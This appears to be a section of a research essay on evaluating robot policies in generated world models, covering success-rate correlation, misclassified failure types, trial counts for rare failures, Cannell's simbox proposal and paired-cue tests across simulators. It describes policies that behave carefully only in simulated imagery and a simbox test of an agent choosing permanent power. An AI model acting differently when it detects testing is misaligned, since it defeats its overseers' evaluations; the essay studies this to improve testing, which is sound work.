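The method also tests a fixed sequence of actions, so it can show that a plan was risky, but not what the policy would do after the beans spilled. It doesn't show how often the spill would happen, since steering could produce a one-in-ten event or a much rarer one. Someone has to describe the bad outcome in advance, so the method is better suited to known dangers than to unexpected habits.

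### What matching success rates leave out

Several world models now predict policies' success rates well. Yin and colleagues tested 18 policies, each in 20 real and 50 generated attempts, and found a Pearson correlation of 0.88 between real and generated success rates. *ProWorld* (2026) reports 0.95 for three policies on four tasks, and *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.98 for six general-purpose policies, each compared over 90 sessions. In the last test, the world model received a ready-made sequence of actions for each session, so no policy had to react to a generated image.

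A high correlation can hide errors about failures. *DreamTrue* fits a line to the predictions of earlier world models:

predicted rate = 0.919 × real rate + 0.087

On this line, the predicted success rate is about 100 percent for a policy that always succeeds and about 9 percent for one that never does. The error is largest for the worst policies because the models show some failed grasps as completed tasks.

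A world model can also predict the right number of failures but the wrong kind. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran the same policies from matching starts in seven world models and in a reference environment, either a physics simulator or a real G1 humanoid. They separated planning failures, such as going for the wrong object, from execution failures, such as dropping the right one. In one example, the robot dropped a cloth in the reference environment, but in the generated version it tried to pick up the basket instead. On RoboTwin, a set of two-armed tasks, the world models' rates for the two kinds of failure were off by 15.9 to 33.5 percentage points on average.

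A robot that drops the cloth it was told to pick up needs a better grip, while one that grabs the basket instead may have learned the wrong goal. Confusing the two is a serious error in a test of dispositions. If the world model does so, developers could spend months correcting a sound goal or overlook a wrong one.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for small changes in the position, angle or size of objects that lowered a policy's success rate in the physics simulator. In 95.2 percent of the RoboTwin comparisons, the world models underestimated the drop. A policy that depends on a cup being in its usual place would therefore look more robust than it is. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) lists a policy's risk profile among the things a simulator should preserve, but its central measure is the correlation between success rates.

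How well a simulator agrees with reality also depends on which policies are compared. Wu and colleagues warn that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that exploits an artifact. Misranking is most likely when the policy trained in the same world model. If generated cups jump into the gripper, a policy that relies on the jump will pass the tests there. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) notes that training a policy in a world model can reveal errors that ordinary validation misses, but someone has to test the policy elsewhere to notice them. Another world model trained on the same recordings may well have the same flaw.

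A policy might be careful only in generated images. Suppose it learns from real recordings, in which operators move fast, and also practices in a generated kitchen, where it is penalized for approaching people quickly. If the generated images are slightly softer than real ones, the policy can do well on both by moving slowly when the image is soft and fast when it is sharp. The robot would then be careful in every test in the generated kitchen, even if the policy couldn't detect that it was being tested. This example is invented, but PilotNet's networks used image distortions that people couldn't see.

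### How many trials rare behavior needs

A delivery robot that hits someone once in a thousand trips is unacceptable, but a test of a few dozen trips would almost certainly miss the problem. If a policy fails with probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent confidence limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent. For 300 trials:

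(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If a policy has zero failures in 300 trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 percent. At that rate, a robot that makes 100 trips a day would fail about once a day. The upper limit is roughly 3/n after n trials without a failure, so ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such trials. At Genie 4's list price, 30,000 one-minute trials would cost about $180,000, which is a lot for one test of one policy but much less than the same trials would cost with people and hardware.

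The trials also have to be independent. If the 300 rollouts come from ten kitchens and the policy always does the same thing in a given kitchen, they amount to only ten trials, and the limit rises to 26 percent. More rollouts in the same kitchens wouldn't lower it.

The calculation also counts only failures that the simulator reproduces and the judge detects. If a world model shows 80 percent of real failures as successes, zero failures in 300 generated trials is compatible with a real failure rate of about 5 percent. An automatic judge may also miss some of the failures that do appear. In examples from *RoboWorld* (2026), a GPT-4 model gave 4 or 5 points out of 5 to rollouts in which the scene had hardly changed.

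### Simboxes

An ambitious proposal for testing dispositions in simulation predates Genie. Jacob Cannell's *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022) suggests raising artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can learn about as broadly as people do, in simulated societies. It calls these simboxes, short for simulation sandboxes. The agents would grow up, cooperate and compete without knowing they lived in a simulation. Ideally they would lack even the concept of a computer, so their worlds would have magic instead of technology. Human judges would score how the agents treated one another and could inspect their thoughts, but the agents would never receive the scores.

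In the final test, one agent gains the power to decide the fate of its world. It can give up its life to resurrect and empower all the others, or keep permanent power at their expense. Cannell also suggests copying the losing agents out of several simulations and asking which winner's world they would rather live in. The tests are meant to evaluate designs for minds, not individual agents. If a design reliably produced altruistic agents, developers would use it to train a new agent for the real world.

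The best argument for simboxes is that some dispositions appear only when an agent has the power to act on them. Nobody can safely give an untested AGI control of the real world to see what it does, but engineers already test cars and nuclear weapons in simulation. The agents' ignorance makes the test more informative, because an agent that expects a reward for good behavior has a reason to behave well whatever it values. Cannell would therefore avoid giving his agents a religion in which gods reward altruism after death.

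In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022), Steven Byrnes calls simbox testing an excellent idea but wants it as an extra layer of protection on top of other reasons to expect safety. He worries that an agent that has never heard of computation differs from one that has, so the same training might produce a kind agent in the simbox and a dangerous one outside. Byrnes thinks the tests are most useful when developers already have a theory of why the agent should be safe, because they then know which failures to look for. Cannell answers that whether people were born in the year 0 or in 2000 seems to matter little for human alignment. That is some reassurance about human minds, but a new design might be less robust.

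*Blog post review* (2022), a sympathetic assessment on the Bayesian Investor blog, raises more concern about the computing power required. A simulated village might be enough to detect a psychopath, but finding out how an agent treats outsiders takes a larger society. An agent in a small world with few resources might also be less ambitious than it would be in ours. A commenter on the review added that the test is useful only if the other inhabitants are intelligent and humanlike, and that nobody can simulate such minds yet.

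SIMA 2 is built on Gemini, and language models of this kind learn from vast amounts of text about computers, simulations and tests of AI. Keeping such an agent ignorant of these subjects would mean giving up much of the training that makes it capable. A small policy that controls one robot arm has no concept of a simulation, but it could still behave differently depending on how the images look, for example by moving slowly only when they are blurry.

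### Separating goals from cues

A more modest test can distinguish a learned goal from a learned cue without keeping the agent ignorant. Take the robot arm that practiced only with red cups, and suppose that the cups in its generated kitchen also had faintly shimmering edges that no other object had. It may have learned to pick up cups, red things or shimmering things. Its developers can find out with a second simulator of a different kind, in which the policy has never trained. A conventional physics engine is a good choice because it doesn't produce the shimmer by itself, and the developers can add it to any object they like. The three possible lessons lead to different choices:

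| Test scene | Learned cups | Learned red things | Learned shimmering things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated world: red cup, blue knife | Cup | Cup | Cup |
| Generated world: blue cup, red knife | Cup | Knife | Cup |
| Physics engine: blue cup, red knife, no shimmer | Cup | Knife | No preference |
| Physics engine: red cup, blue knife, shimmer on the knife | Cup | Cup | Knife |

Changing the colors in the generated world shows whether a policy pursues red things, but finding out whether it pursues the shimmer requires testing it in the physics engine.

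The developers would run the scenes in pairs that differ at the start in only one way, much as Zhang and colleagues did when they moved or resized objects. They would record which object the gripper approaches first, rather than whether it completes the task, because unfamiliar images could make the arm clumsy even if its goal is right. Suppose they move the shimmer from the cup to the knife in 40 pairs, and the arm's choice follows the shimmer in 12, changes the opposite way in 1 and stays the same in the rest. If the shimmer had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 1 would occur only about 3 times in 1,000.

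Developers should write down their predictions before testing a policy in a second simulator, and they should not use the results to choose between versions of the policy. Otherwise the second simulator gradually becomes part of training, as NVIDIA's did when its developers kept every change that raised the simulator score.

The last step is a few dozen trials on a real table, with a blunt plastic knife, to check whether the real arm makes the same choices as it did in the simulators. The most informative scenes are those in which the two simulators led to different choices. If the arm chooses the cup in both simulators but the knife on the real table, the policy is responding to something in the real images that both simulators lack. These trials can't show that a failure is rare, since even 60 trials without one are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 5 percent.

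The paired scenes can rule out only the cues that someone thought to vary, and a large vision-language-action model might distinguish both simulators from the real world. A physics engine is also less useful for testing whether a robot pushes past people, because its simulated people react only as programmed. To test that, developers would have to rely more on real trials with a padded dummy, which can at least measure how hard the robot pushes.
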